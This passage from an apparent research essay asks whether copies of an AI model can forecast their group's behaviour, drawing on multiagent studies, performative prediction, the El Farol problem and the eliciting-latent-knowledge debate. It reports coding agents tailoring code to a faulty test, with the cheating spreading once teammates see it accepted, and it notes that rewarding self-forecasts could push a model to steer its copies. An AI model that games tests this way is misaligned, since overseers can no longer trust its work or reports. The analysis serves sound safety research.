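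Itkin looked for this pattern in the 9,455 records of El and colleagues' debates. Itkin fitted small statistical models to predict each agent's next opinion from different sets of information, then used the models to simulate whole debates.

Itkin found that using the current opinions of an agent's contacts improved predictions of individual agents in all 16 settings. It also improved group forecasts on new questions, on average. When the network was new too, the gain for individual predictions was almost as large, but the gain for group forecasts was uncertain. Adding agents' past opinions improved individual predictions in 15 of the 16 settings but made no clear difference to group forecasts.

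The sharpest reversal came from Llama agents discussing matters of opinion on new networks.

| Information the statistical model used | Error on individual choices (log loss) | Error in the group's average, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| The agent's own opinions | 0.224 | 9 |
| Also the group's average opinion | 0.183 | 21 |
| Also the opinions of the agent's contacts | 0.145 | 27 |

Each addition improved the model's predictions of individual agents but worsened its predictions of the group. Itkin chose this case because it shows a reversal, so it isn't typical. In 14 of the 16 settings, adding the contacts' opinions reduced the error in the predicted group average, though often by too little to rule out chance. Another apparent reversal, in which past opinions improved forecasts for one model and worsened them for another, did not recur on 24 new statements.

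These statistical models learned from debates that had already happened, so their forecasts are not self-predictions. The lesson still applies to a model trained to describe itself better. If it predicts its own next choice more accurately, there is reason to hope it will also forecast group outcomes better, but only a comparison with real groups can show whether it does.

### Situations that copies create for each other

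In the cases so far, the forecaster knew which situations to measure. But groups of agents also produce situations that don't arise when one agent works alone, and the forecaster may not know to measure those. These situations may soon matter more. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) calls it plausible that interaction between AI agents will exceed interaction that involves people.

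Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, gave coding agents problems in which one test was wrong, so every correct solution failed it. Vaid told the agents not to tailor code to the tests, and to stop and explain if they couldn't complete the task. Agents running GPT-5.6 Luna cheated 7% of the time when working alone.

Vaid then put them in teams of 4 or 16 with a shared record of the code teammates had submitted in the previous round. An automatic check labelled code as accepted if it passed the visible tests. Of the agents that saw an accepted cheat in the record, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work.

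Suppose a team has 16 copies, each with a 7% chance of cheating in the first round. If they act independently, the chance that at least one cheats is 1 − 0.93^16, or 69%. If the whole team then sees that cheat marked as accepted, 94% of the copies cheat in the next round. Averaged over many teams, the second-round cheating rate is about 66%, while a forecast based on copies working alone would be 7%.

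The real teams started cheating faster than that. A third of the agents cheated in the first round, when the record was still empty. Vaid traced this to one sentence in the team instructions, which said that code passing the visible tests would be accepted. Lone agents given this sentence cheated in 30 of 68 cases. A tester who gave a single copy the team's exact instructions would therefore have caught the early cheating, but not the rise to 94%.

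Catching the cheats didn't fully protect the team either. In one experiment, an AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, and 34% of the agents who then saw those cheats in the record cheated anyway. On one problem, in networks of 256 agents with no labels and one agent that always cheated, 44% of agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the others. On another problem, none of the 3,055 agents cheated.

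Models that behave similarly alone can behave very differently in a team. With no cheat in the record, GPT-4.1 cheated 9% of the time and GPT-5.6 Terra 17%. After one accepted cheat, GPT-4.1 cheated more often than Terra, at 86% versus 58%. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated in any condition, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat. All of these tasks were programming problems with a single faulty test, and Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments, so the results provide little evidence of how often cheating starts to spread in ordinary work.

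Agents can also fail as a group without copying each other. In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) asked a single agent and a team of nine agents (one manager and eight coders) running the same model to build a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program had to catch at least 95% of sepsis cases and keep the average cost below $1,000 per patient, but it was impossible to do both.

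The teams' programs caught 59 percentage points fewer cases than the single agent's with Claude Mythos Preview, and about one point fewer with Claude Sonnet 4.6. On a second job, building a news recommender that avoids misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap of the five models, at 3 points. An operator could not have predicted how a team would do on one job from the single agent's results or from the size of the gap on the other job.

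Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of the sepsis gap to diffusion of responsibility. Each coder had to write one part of the program. Agents in teams were less likely than a single agent to run the whole program on real data, notice that it missed sick patients, or try to fix the problem once they noticed it. Controlling for these three behaviours removed 84% of the single agent's advantage. The behaviours explained the gap on the news recommender less well. A language model with access to each run's outcome judged whether the behaviours had occurred, and that access may have influenced its judgments.

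If asked whether it would check that such a program catches sick patients, a copy may truthfully say yes, because it imagines doing the whole job itself. A coder assigned one module is in a different context, and users usually want it to keep to its assignment. Although the weights never changed, the teams returned to the single agent's level most reliably when the manager wrote a safety specification and made one coder responsible for the safety of the whole program.

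### When agents share a resource

Agents that work for different people can interfere with each other even if each serves its own user sensibly. Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen (2026), in *Worse Together*, studied this in 77 scenarios where users shared a computing budget, a clinic's calendar, a group order or booking, or a deadline for software changes. They compared a single coordinator that served everyone with teams that had one agent per user.

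In the computing scenarios, the researchers' jobs needed more than the overnight budget could cover. Teams of Claude Opus 5 agents achieved 30% of the best possible value, while the coordinator achieved 64%. One reason may be that many agents did nothing. With Claude Sonnet 5, the share of agents that ever acted fell from 66% in teams of four to 10% in teams of sixteen, or from about 2.6 active agents per team to 1.6. A forecaster who applied the 66% rate to a team of sixteen would predict more than six times the actual number of active agents. The scenarios also differed between team sizes, so team size may not be the only cause of the drop.

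The group orders and bookings show how much can depend on timing. In each, one user had a particular request, such as ordering only a side dish, but another agent might place the final order. In 94% to 99% of the completed team runs, a message with the request was sent to the agent that placed the order, but in only 47% to 67% was it in that agent's context by the time of the order. Agents honoured the request 56% to 68% of the time when they had it in context, and 19% to 36% of the time when they didn't.

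Paliskara and colleagues then reran failed cases with a check that blocked the order until the agent had read its messages. With the check, 73% of the failed Opus 5 runs succeeded, compared with 46% when rerun without it. The check changed when information reached the agent, which no description of the agent's own behaviour would have covered.

More communication didn't always help. At the clinic, teams of Opus 5 agents that could write shared patient notes but couldn't message each other succeeded in 81% of urgent cases. Teams that could also send messages succeeded in 70%. A tester looking at only one copy would have had little reason to expect messaging to lower the success rate.

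### Feedback through the outside world

Copies that never communicate can still affect each other through the outside world. For example, the savers' sales can lower share prices, and the fall can frighten other savers into asking for advice.

Suppose the copies' first round of advice leads to $25 billion of sales, and every dollar sold prompts another 50 cents of sales in the next round. The total is 25 + 12.5 + 6.25 + … = $50 billion. If every dollar prompts another 90 cents instead, the total is $250 billion. A developer who replayed last month's messages would measure only the advice behind the first $25 billion. How much further selling each dollar prompts depends on the policy, the buyers in the market, and how easily savers get frightened.

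*Understanding Misalignment in AI Agents* (Pan, 2026) describes early experiments on loops of this kind. GPT-4 wrote social media posts about news stories, and in each round it tried to write a post more engaging than the best one so far. Over about ten rounds, the posts became more engaging and more toxic. The same thing happened when four agents competed and each saw the most engaging post that any of them had written in the previous round.

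The rise in toxicity became statistically detectable only after several rounds, so a test of single posts would have missed it. This evidence is modest because another language model judged which posts were engaging in place of human readers, toxicity stayed at roughly 0.1 or below on a scale from 0 to 1, and GPT-4 is several generations old.

### Whether the policy already contains the answer

Arguably, all of this is still in the policy, which also covers how an agent acts after seeing a teammate's accepted cheat. Vaid's agents had fixed weights, so the same weights produced 7% alone and 94% in a team. In several of the experiments, Vaid tested a single copy with no teammates present, by giving one agent at a time a record containing a real agent's cheat.

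A copy's policy does include how it responds to other copies, so interaction adds nothing mysterious. But the policy contains these facts only as responses to particular situations, and a forecaster has to know which situations to ask about. A forecaster who asks only how often a copy cheats won't learn that it cheats after seeing a cheat accepted.

Testing every situation soon becomes impossible. Suppose 20 features might matter, such as whether there is a shared record, whether it labels a cheat as accepted, and whether anyone has objected. If each is either present or absent, there are about a million combinations, and 100 trials of each would take about 100 million runs. Testing the features one at a time isn't enough, because they can interact. When an honest teammate posted a warning about the faulty test, 20% of Vaid's agents cheated if the record didn't label the cheat, but 82% did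 if it marked the cheat as accepted.

A model could suggest some of the questions itself. Social scientists have studied conformity and diffusion of responsibility in people for decades, and a model trained on their work could warn that teams of agents might show them too. That warning would be useful to a tester, but it wouldn't include how often the behavior occurs. It would apply equally to GPT-5.6 Luna, which cheated 94% of the time after seeing an accepted cheat, and to Claude Opus 5.5, which never did.

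Running a group is often a better way to find the right questions, because the agents produce records, messages and divisions of labour that a tester might not have imagined. The tester can then measure how a single copy responds to each of them and simulate larger groups, as Flint and colleagues did for the naming game. But running a group can take a lot of computation. Running 74 of Paliskara and colleagues' scenarios once each with a team of Opus 5 agents uses about 3.4 billion tokens, the word fragments that models read and write. A small group may also never reach the situations that matter in a large one. Most of the Sonnet 5 agents did some work in a team of four, but nine out of ten did nothing in a team of sixteen.

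## Forecasts that change what the copies do

In the cases so far, no copy learned what the forecaster expected. But a developer might publish a forecast or put it in the copies' instructions, and the copies may then act differently because of it.

Suppose that the savers' copies are about to recommend $25 billion of sales. A developer who works this out and tells nobody has a correct forecast. If the developer gives the figure to every copy, the copies may respond to the risk of a falling market by advising their savers to sell less. If every $1 billion of forecast sales lowers the recommended total by $0.4 billion, the copies will recommend only $15 billion, and the forecast will be wrong even though the developer understood the policy perfectly.

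*Performative Prediction* (Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023) traces this problem to Oskar Morgenstern, who argued in 1928 that an authoritative economic forecast changes the economy and so invalidates itself. Other forecasts help make themselves true. If a website predicts that a visitor will like a video and therefore displays it prominently, the visitor is more likely to watch it.

### Public forecasts that come true

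In 1954, Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani, and separately Herbert Simon, answered Morgenstern mathematically. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner explain that Grunberg and Modigliani distinguished private predictions, which affect nothing, from public ones, and asked when a public prediction can still come true.

Let *R*(*f*) be the outcome when everyone reads the forecast *f*. The forecast is correct if *f* = *R*(*f*), which means that *f* is a *fixed point* of *R*.

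For example, copies that plan deliveries might choose between routes A and B after reading a forecast of the share that will take A. The higher the forecast, the fewer choose A:

*R*(*f*) = 0.9 − 0.8*f*

| Forecast share on A | Actual share on A | Forecast error |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 90% | 90 points too low |
| 20% | 74% | 54 points too low |
| 50% | 50% | None |
| 60% | 42% | 18 points too high |
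| 100% | 10% | 90 points too high |

A fixed point exists whenever the response is continuous, meaning that the outcome never jumps when the forecast changes slightly. A share can't be below 0% or above 100%, so a forecast of 0% is never too high and a forecast of 100% is never too low. The error must therefore be zero for at least one forecast in that range, and that forecast is a fixed point.

The savers' copies respond to a forecast *f* according to *R*(*f*) = 25 − 0.4*f*, with both amounts in billions of dollars. The forecast equals the response at about $17.9 billion. For the same policy, the correct forecast is therefore $25 billion if no copy reads it and about $17.9 billion if they all do.

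If the copies don't otherwise interact, a developer can look for the fixed point before publishing a forecast, by showing each candidate forecast to a sample of fresh copies and recording what they choose. A language model reads the forecast as text, so strict continuity doesn't apply, but the argument still holds approximately. If the developer tries every whole percentage from 0 to 100, and the outcome never changes by more than 3 points from one forecast to the next, at least one forecast will be within 2 points of the outcome it causes.

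### Learning from repeated forecasts

A forecaster who doesn't know *R* can publish a guess, see what happens, and publish that outcome as the next forecast. On the delivery routes, a first forecast of 60% leads to forecasts of 42%, 56%, 45% and so on. Each error is 0.8 times the size of the last, so the forecasts converge to 50%.

This fails if the copies react too strongly to the forecast. With *R*(*f*) = 1.5 − 2*f*, cut off at 0 and 1, a forecast of 50% would come true. But a forecaster who starts at 55% and publishes each outcome as the next forecast will go to 40%, 70%, 10% and 100%, then alternate between 0% and 100%. Publishing the average of the last forecast and the last outcome would fix the problem. The forecasts would then go from 55% to 47.5%, 51.3% and 49.4%, and eventually settle at 50%.

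Perdomo and colleagues founded the field of *performative prediction* in 2020 to study the same loop in machine learning, where a developer repeatedly retrains a model on data that its earlier predictions have influenced. Their main theorem, as Hardt and Mendler-Dünner present it, gives a condition under which retraining settles down:

distance from the stable point after *k* rounds ≤ (*εβ*/*γ*)^*k* × starting distance

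*ε* measures how much the data shift when the model changes, *β* how much the training signal changes when the data shift, and *γ* how sharply the loss curves around its minimum. Retraining converges if *εβ*/*γ* is below 1. For a single number scored by its squared error, *β* and *γ* are equal, so the condition is that *ε* is below 1. In the first route example *ε* is 0.8, and in the second it is 2.

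The theorem assumes that the loss is bowl-shaped in the model's parameters, which isn't true of large neural networks. It also assumes that the same model always produces the same data. Brown, Hod and Kalemaj (2020), in *Performative Prediction in a Stateful World*, extended the theory to populations whose response also depends on their current state. For instance, copies that remember last week's false forecast might pay less attention to this week's. *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals* (2026) proved that retraining can converge even under strong feedback. This requires that some part of the outcome, possibly a small one, doesn't depend on the model, and that each update is suitably limited.

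A stable model is the best available predictor of the data it helped produce, but another model might produce data that are easier to predict. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner therefore distinguish *learning*, which improves predictions of the current world, from *steering*, which improves predictions by changing the world.

Steering could be a problem if a developer rewards a model for forecasting its copies accurately. If copies choose format A with whatever probability the published forecast gives, forecasts of 50% and 100% both come true, but the first leaves each copy's choice a coin toss while the second makes every choice predictable. A model rewarded for predicting individual choices would therefore do best by publishing a forecast that makes all the copies choose the same format.

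### Forecasts that defeat themselves

Suppose that every copy avoids the route that is forecast to be busier. If the forecast puts more than 50% of the copies on A, they all take B, and if it puts less than 50% on A, they all take A. Any forecast that one route will be busier is therefore wrong, however well the forecaster knows the policy.

If the forecast is an exact tie, neither route is predicted to be busier, so the outcome depends on how the copies break ties. If they all choose A by default, the tie forecast is wrong too, and no correct public forecast exists. If each copy tosses a coin, the forecast is right on average. Among 1,000 copies, the number on A would typically differ from 500 by about 16 and would be exactly 500 only about 2.5% of the time.

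The 1954 argument doesn't apply here because the response jumps at 50%. *Fixed points and free will* argues more generally that an agent able to defy even a forecast stated in probabilities must respond discontinuously. It adds that physics seems to rule out true discontinuities, since even a transistor switches gradually. A model's probabilities could still change a great deal between a forecast of "49%" and one of "51%".

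A forecaster can also randomise. With the contrarian routes, it could toss a coin each day to decide whether to forecast that 49% or 51% of the copies will take A. On 49% days all the copies take A, and on 51% days they all take B. The forecasts and outcomes both average 50%, but every forecast is off by 51 points.

Perdomo (2025), in *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*, proves that however abruptly people respond to forecasts, a forecaster can efficiently learn a randomised rule whose predictions pass a chosen set of calibration tests, as long as outcomes stay within a fixed range. These tests check whether forecasts match outcomes on average, both overall and within chosen groups of cases. But Perdomo also shows that such a rule may explain none of the variation in outcomes. Passing the tests is therefore weak evidence that a forecast of the copies' behaviour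 would help anyone who has to act on it.

### Why identical copies crowd together

Copies can also make their own forecasts wrong by acting on them. The economist Brian Arthur described the classic case in 1994 and named it after El Farol, a bar in Santa Fe. *Shedding light on El Farol* gives a version in which 100 customers decide independently whether to go to a bar with 60 seats. If they all expect a crowd, nobody goes, and if they all expect an empty bar, everybody goes. *Statistical mechanics of socio-economic systems with heterogeneous agents* concludes that the situation forces people's expectations to diverge.

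If identical copies are deterministic and have the same information, they all make the same choice, so attendance is always 0 or 100.

More thinking doesn't help the copies produce a crowd of 60. Each copy could first run a fresh copy to see what it would do, and then do the opposite. If the fresh copy decides to go without simulating anyone, all 100 copies stay at home. With one more layer of simulation, all 100 go, and further layers keep switching the crowd between 0 and 100.

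Randomising partly solves the problem. If each copy has a 60% chance of going, about 60 turn up, but the bar is still overfull on about 46% of nights. Lowering the chance to 50% cuts that to under 2% of nights but leaves ten seats empty on average.

However, each copy has to follow the lottery even when one option looks better. If the other 99 copies each go with a 60% chance, there is room for one more on about 51% of nights, and the bar is already overfull on only about 41%. A copy that always takes the better bet would therefore go, and all the others would go for the same reason.

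A signal that differs between copies works even better. If a developer numbers the copies from 1 to 100 and their policy is that numbers 1 to 60 go tonight, exactly 60 go. The numbers can be arbitrary, and the developer can rotate them to be fair. In this case, sharing a policy helps the copies predict one another, because each knows what rule the others will apply to their numbers.

Language models choose their words partly at random, but this prevents overcrowding only if the probabilities are suitable. Copies that each answer "go" 99% of the time would overfill the bar every night.

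In *Three AI-agents walk into a bar*, Mori and Johnson (2026) had language models play small versions of the game, with three or four agents and room for one or two. Each agent knew the number of players, the capacity and recent attendance, but not that the others were language models. Over 43 runs, groups of larger models exceeded capacity in 72.5% of rounds and groups of smaller ones in 53.8%. If each agent had instead attended at random, with a probability equal to capacity divided by the number of players, groups would have exceeded capacity in about 26% of rounds with three agents and one place, and 31% with four agents and two places.

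Mori and Johnson think agents exceed capacity because they reason similarly about a shared history and so move together. That may be part of the explanation, but the scoring rule probably matters too, because the researchers told agents to maximise their own points. With three agents and one place, if each randomised in its own best interest, each would go half the time and together they would exceed capacity in half of the rounds, which is close to the smaller models' rate. The agents also weren't identical copies, because they had different personality prompts, such as "contrarian" or "optimist". The comparison by model size didn't control for all other differences between runs.

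Communication may help agents spread out. In *Emergent Social Dynamics of LLM Agents in the El Farol Bar Problem* (2025), 20 agents could talk to each other and formed social groups. According to Mori and Johnson's summary, attendance fluctuated slightly above the bar's threshold.

### Popper, MacKay and the limits of self-prediction

Philosophers have asked whether a predictor can forecast a world that contains the predictor. In 1950, Karl Popper argued that even a fully mechanical calculating machine couldn't predict all of its own future states. One difficulty is that the machine would need a complete and current description of itself, but producing that description changes the machine. Takács traces another version of the argument to Kurt Gödel's proof that consistent formal systems powerful enough for arithmetic can neither prove nor disprove some statements.

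If Popper is right, no machine can have complete knowledge of its own future. A machine may still be able to predict particular facts about itself, such as which language its next reply will be in, and a second machine might be able to predict the first one completely. A forecast of how many copies will choose route A is a single number, so it doesn't require the complete self-description that Popper ruled out.

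Dorst, in *Laws, Melodies, and the Paradox of Predictability*, describes a device that reads a prediction of whether it will turn on its red light or its green one, then turns on the other. Any prediction fed into it will be false, whatever the predictor knows and however fast it calculates. Yet the device follows a fixed rule, and Ismael (2019) points out in *Determinism, Counterpredictive Devices, and the Impossibility of Laplacean Intelligences* that determinism doesn't prevent such a device from being built. This suggests a problem with Takács's stronger conclusion, that no omniscient predictor can exist and that determinism therefore contradicts itself.

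Dorst notes that an intelligence watching from outside the universe could predict what the device does, because the device would never receive the prediction. The conflict arises only if the device receives a prediction and works properly. Dorst compares this to Alan Turing's proof that no program can always tell whether other programs will halt, which also works by building a program that does the opposite of what the predictor predicts.

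Donald MacKay, a neuroscientist and pioneer of information theory, applied similar reasoning to human choice. His best-known statement of the argument is a 1960 paper in *Mind*, and he also gives it briefly in *Need Human Choice Imply Physical Indeterminateness?* A person is about to choose between porridge and prunes, and an observer knows every detail of the person's brain. If the brain is deterministic, the observer can predict the choice correctly as long as the person doesn't see the prediction. Reading the prediction changes the person's brain, so it is no longer in the state the prediction was based on. If the observer revises the prediction to account for this change, the observer must then account for the effect of the revised prediction, and so on without end.

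This shows only that a prediction based on someone's state before reading it may fail after they read it. An announced prediction can still hold, since someone who wants porridge whatever they read will still choose it. The fixed-point argument also resolves the endless regress, at least when responses are continuous, because a forecaster can solve *f* = *R*(*f*) directly instead of correcting the forecast repeatedly.

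MacKay wanted to defend free choice in a deterministic world. In his view, a prediction that is correct for the silent observer has no "unconditional claim" on the chooser's belief, so the choice remains open for the chooser. Coghill (2023), in *A Critical Analysis of Donald M. MacKay's Contribution to Theology and Science*, finds a modal fallacy in this argument (a mistake in reasoning about what is necessary or possible) but thinks restating it in terms of possible worlds can repair it. Whether the argument succeeds makes little difference to forecasting, because a forecast can come true even if the reader was free to reject it.

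A forecast is harder to keep secret from copies of a model than from MacKay's diner. If one copy can work out the forecast from information the others also have, they can all work it out, and contrarian copies could make it wrong even if nobody announced it.

### Copies that expect to act alike

A copy that expects the others to act as it does has already made a simple forecast of the group, and this forecast can change its choice. In the prisoner's dilemma, two players each decide whether to cooperate. Each gets 3 points if both cooperate and 1 point if neither does. If only one cooperates, it gets nothing and the other gets 5.

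Let *q* be the probability that the other player makes the same choice. Cooperating then earns 3*q* points on average, and refusing earns *q* + 5(1 − *q*), or 5 − 4*q*. Cooperating earns more if *q* is above 5/7, or about 71%. Philosophers disagree about whether this is a good reason to cooperate, since neither player's choice causes the other's. But if copies do reason this way, expecting cooperation can lead them to cooperate, which makes the forecast correct.

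Za, Panos and Čuhel (2026), in *Towards Predictive Models of Strategic Behaviour in Large Language Model Agents*, tested what drives such cooperation, using more than 200,000 decisions by seven frontier models. They found that models cooperated because they inferred that the other player's policy was correlated with their own, even when self-recognition seemed to be the cause. The models cooperated as much with a correlated stranger as with a correlated copy of themselves.

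The forecast therefore depends on how similar the copies believe their policies are. Telling them they are all the same model may have little effect unless they infer that they will act alike. That inference can be wrong, since copies with different instructions may behave quite differently.

Models also vary in how they use such information. Za and colleagues found that the same instruction to be rational had opposite effects on different models, and *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* reports that models differ drastically in how they respond to signals of similarity. Affonso (2026), in *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*, tested 25 models on 38 games. The models behaved similarly in coordination games, but their cooperation rates ranged from 1.5% for GPT-5 Nano to 71.5% for Claude Opus 4.6 and changed unpredictably between versions of a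 model.

After observing a model in 5 to 10 scenarios, Za and colleagues could account for an average of 51%, and up to 70%, of the variation in its behaviour in new scenarios. These forecasts are useful but have large errors, and the researchers made them by observing the model from outside.

### What copies can still predict

A developer can put one copy in the position of MacKay's silent observer by giving it deployment logs that the other copies lack, asking it for a forecast, and keeping the answer out of the deployment. Its forecast then can't change what the others do. In the savers' case, that copy should answer $25 billion. If every saver asks and every copy gives the same figure, the answer is in effect public, and it should be $17.9 billion.

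Copies that all hold the same forecast can still be right about facts it barely affects, such as how many conversations will be in French. They can also predict a convention correctly if each copy wants to match the rest. "Everyone will use format A" comes true if they all believe it, but the same forecast about format B may too, so the copies need a shared reason to expect one over the other. Finally, they can predict rates that change smoothly with the forecast, or rates that come from each copy choosing at random with odds it will stick to. If a hundred copies each have a 60% chance of going to the El Farol bar, they can all expect about 60 to turn up.

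The copies can't correctly predict an outcome that they will all act to prevent. In the El Farol bar problem, identical, deterministic copies can't agree on a correct attendance figure, but each can correctly predict that attendance will be either 0 or 100. A copy that reports this to its developer gives the developer a good reason to assign each copy a different number.

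## Whether an outcome that could be computed counts as known

Some group outcomes are easy to calculate from the right numbers. For example, four percentages were enough to predict which file format a large group of copies would settle on. If a model could do such a calculation but hasn't, it isn't obvious whether it already knows the result. The table sets out the argument that it does know.

| Step in the argument | Inputs it overlooks | Computing it requires |
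|---|---|---|
| The policy is a program, and every copy runs it. | None | None |
| So a copy can find out what the policy does, by describing itself or running a fresh copy. | Which contexts to ask about | About 10,000 runs to measure one 25% rate with a standard error of 0.4 points |
| What the copies do together is a function of the policy. | The context distribution, the number of copies, the interaction structure and the initial state | None, because this is a claim about the world |
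| So the model has what it needs to work out the outcome. | Any of those four that nobody has supplied | Anything from one multiplication to a rerun of the whole deployment |
| Whoever can work something out already knows it. | None | None, because this step treats the work as already done |

The argument fails for a copy advising one saver because the policy is only one of five inputs. A developer can fix that by supplying the other four. The remaining dispute is over the last step, which treats an outcome the model could compute as one it already represents.

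### Knowing everything that follows

Epistemic logic, the branch of logic that deals with knowledge, usually accepts that step. In its standard models, an agent knows a fact if the fact holds in every possible world that the agent hasn't ruled out. Halpern and Pucella, in *Dealing With Logical Omniscience*, point out that such an agent also knows everything that follows from what it knows. If K*p* means that the agent knows *p*, then

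(K*p* and K(*p* → *q*)) → K*q*

The same rule then applies to whatever follows from *q*, and so on. Logicians call this *logical omniscience*. A logically omniscient copy would know the probability of every group outcome as soon as it received the five inputs, even if the calculation would take a computer a century.

No real agent knows everything that follows from what it knows. In *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity* (2011), the computer scientist Scott Aaronson notes that someone can know the rules of chess without knowing whether White has a forced win. But it is hard to say which consequences an agent does know. Aaronson borrows an example from the philosopher Robert Stalnaker. Many people can quickly confirm that 43 × 37 = 1,591, but few can quickly name the prime factors of 1,591, although both answers contain the same information.

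Group forecasts can also be easier to check than to produce. To check whether a naming-game group would stay in a proposed final state, a forecaster puts the 1,365 shares into the rate equation once and sees whether any of them change. Finding that state requires stepping the equation forward many times. So a copy might be able to confirm a forecast that it couldn't have produced.

Aaronson suggests that knowing something often means having a method rather than a stored fact. For example, people who know Spanish can answer endless questions in it within a reasonable time. On this view, a model knows how its copies behave if it can turn descriptions of deployments into correct forecasts quickly enough. This view suits group outcomes because each new deployment needs a new answer.

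"Quickly enough" still needs a numerical limit. Simulating ten million copies can take as much computation as the deployment it is meant to predict, yet it counts as efficient by the standard computer scientists usually use. That standard requires only that running time grow no faster than a fixed power of the size of the problem, and simulating twice as many copies takes only twice as long.

Halpern and Pucella compare four ways to describe agents that are not logically omniscient. One is *algorithmic knowledge*. The agent has a procedure that answers "Yes", "No" or "?" to each question, and it knows only the facts that get a "Yes". A copy that answers "?" when a saver asks for this month's total is using a good procedure. Another approach requires the agent to be *aware* of a fact before it can know it. This rules out a forecaster who could have measured how often agents cheat after seeing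 an accepted cheat, but never thought of the question. (The other two approaches list the agent's knowledge fact by fact, or let the agent treat some logically impossible worlds as possible.)

In *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) call a fact *knowable* for an agent if the agent's observations always give one answer a probability of 1. They assume that agents make the best possible use of what they have learned about the world, however much computation that takes. This definition is too loose for forecasts about large groups, because a fact that takes a billion years to calculate can count as knowable. It is also too strict, because it excludes forecasts that are almost certain. If each of ten million copies has a 25% chance of giving in to its user, about 2.5 million will give in, give or take a few thousand. Yet "more than two million will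 give in" is not knowable, because its probability is very slightly below 1.

### Demski's three levels

Abram Demski, an AI alignment researcher, has tried to define knowledge in a way that accounts for how much computing it requires. Demski describes three levels of knowledge that a reporter might have to convey, with level 3 requiring the most computing.

Level 3 covers everything an ideal reasoner could infer from the model's internal activity. Demski objects that this goes well beyond what the model knows. If the model knows how a row of dominoes is set up, a level 3 reporter has to know how they will fall.

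Demski also used dominoes in an earlier post, *ELK Thought Dump*, to examine the philosopher Robert Nozick's idea that knowledge tracks the truth. According to Nozick, people know a fact if they believe it, would still believe it if it were true, and wouldn't if it were false. A model that sees the first domino tip and knows nothing will interfere surely knows that the last one will fall. But if somebody secretly held up the last domino, the model would still expect it to fall, so it seems to fail Nozick's test. Demski therefore asks only whether the belief and the fact are reliably correlated. A copy that always forecasts $25 billion of sales, however many savers there are, fails even this easier test, although it will be right in some months.

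Level 2 covers what a "computationally close" version of the model could report. Demski compares two people who own a book about a fast sorting method. One can look the method up and use it, so in a practical sense that person knows it. The other person's copy is encrypted, so that person doesn't know the method in this sense.

To make this precise, Demski imagines a program that reads a full record of the model's computation. The program first outputs whether it can settle a given question in this case and then, if it can, outputs the answer. If *K* is the program's length and *T* its running time, the model has *L-knowledge* of the answer when the program can settle the question and

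*K* + log *T* < *L*

The program must be able to decline to answer. Otherwise every yes-or-no fact would count as known, because one of two tiny programs, "always yes" and "always no", would be right. Demski admits that a program could still satisfy this rule trivially by recognising a single case and declining to answer all the others. When the program answers, it must never be wrong, so a method that is right 95% of the time does not qualify. Most group forecasts would fail this requirement, and Demski suggests that a relaxed version might allow some errors.

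The formula also gives running time very little weight. If the logarithm is to base 2, doubling the running time adds only as much as lengthening the program by one bit. Simulating ten million copies instead of one adds about 23 bits, or roughly three characters of text. Trying every possible 128-bit key to the encrypted book adds about 128 bits, although the search would take far longer than the universe has existed. Any limit *L* high enough to allow a useful program would probably allow both, so excluding the encrypted book would require a formula that gives time more weight.

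Level 1 adds that the model must know what it knows. Demski imagines someone who believes that water is made of tiny demons but whose predictions all agree with ordinary chemistry. In a sense this person knows chemistry without realising it.

The three levels give different answers about the 1,000 GPT-4o copies that always settle on "African" in the naming game.

| Level | A copy that is only playing | A copy that also knows the rules for the whole group, its size and its starting state |
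|---|---|---|
| 3: anything that follows from its state | Doesn't know, because its activity could be the same in a group of three, where either word may win | Knows, because its weights fix its responses and the responses fix the outcome |
| 2: anything a close version could report | Doesn't know | Knows, if a version that can query itself 1,365 times and run a simulation counts as close |
| 1: anything it knows that it knows | Doesn't know | Knows only if it realises that it can get the answer this way |

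A GPT-4o copy might notice that it has no initial preference between the two words and so predict an even split. That forecast would be wrong but not dishonest, because, as Demski points out, deceiving someone requires knowing that one could tell the truth. Level 1 may therefore be enough for detecting deception, though Demski has no formal definition of it yet.

Demski also argues that a definition of knowledge can safely be too broad, since a reporter that tells people more than the model knows does no harm. That is reasonable as far as safety goes, but to report a group outcome that the model hasn't worked out, the reporter would have to do the forecasting itself, which would require more computation.

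### Whether training rewards tracking the total

Paul Christiano, one of the researchers who introduced ELK, replied to Demski with a narrower test, under which a model knows *X* if it behaves differently depending on *X* to get a lower loss. This test excludes facts that the model never uses, even if a close version of the model could report them, and includes facts that the model uses without being aware of them.

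A copy trained to give good advice one conversation at a time doesn't know the savers' total by this test. Copies trained on a shared task seem more likely to pass, but they can fail too. Suppose a developer trains 100 copies on the El Farol problem and rewards them whenever the 60-seat bar is busy but not overfull. They can do well if each goes half the time. If the developer then runs 200 copies, about 100 will turn up for the 60 seats, because the copies learned a rule that suits a group of 100 and their behaviour never depended on the number of copies.

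To reward copies for tracking the size of their group, the developer would have to vary it during training and give them some clue to it, such as the previous night's attendance. If the copies attended less often when the clue suggested a larger group, they would pass Christiano's test. The developer could check this by changing the clue and counting how many attended.

Friedl and colleagues rely on a theorem that an agent must have learned an accurate model of its environment if it chooses almost perfectly however that environment changes. The theorem has a related condition, that the agent's reward depends on the environment in a suitable way. The reward for advising one saver doesn't depend on how many others are asking, so the theorem gives no reason to expect a copy to represent that number. In its basic form, the theorem also assumes that the agent's decisions affect only its reward,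 which isn't true of copies whose advice moves share prices.

If earlier models wrote some of the web text in a new model's training data, training could reward the new model for tracking how much they wrote and in what style, because this might help it predict the text slightly better. But the new model would be learning what copies of the earlier models did, which may be a poor guide to what its own copies will do.

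Christiano accepts that the test isn't well defined. For now, he would rather work on cases where a model obviously knows something and settle the borderline ones later. He also warns that arguments that ELK is impossible often depend on cases where it is unclear whether the model knows the answer. It is similarly unclear whether a copy knows a total that it could compute but has never used, so a method for ELK that failed to extract the total would be weak evidence against that method.

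### Competing with any simpler computation

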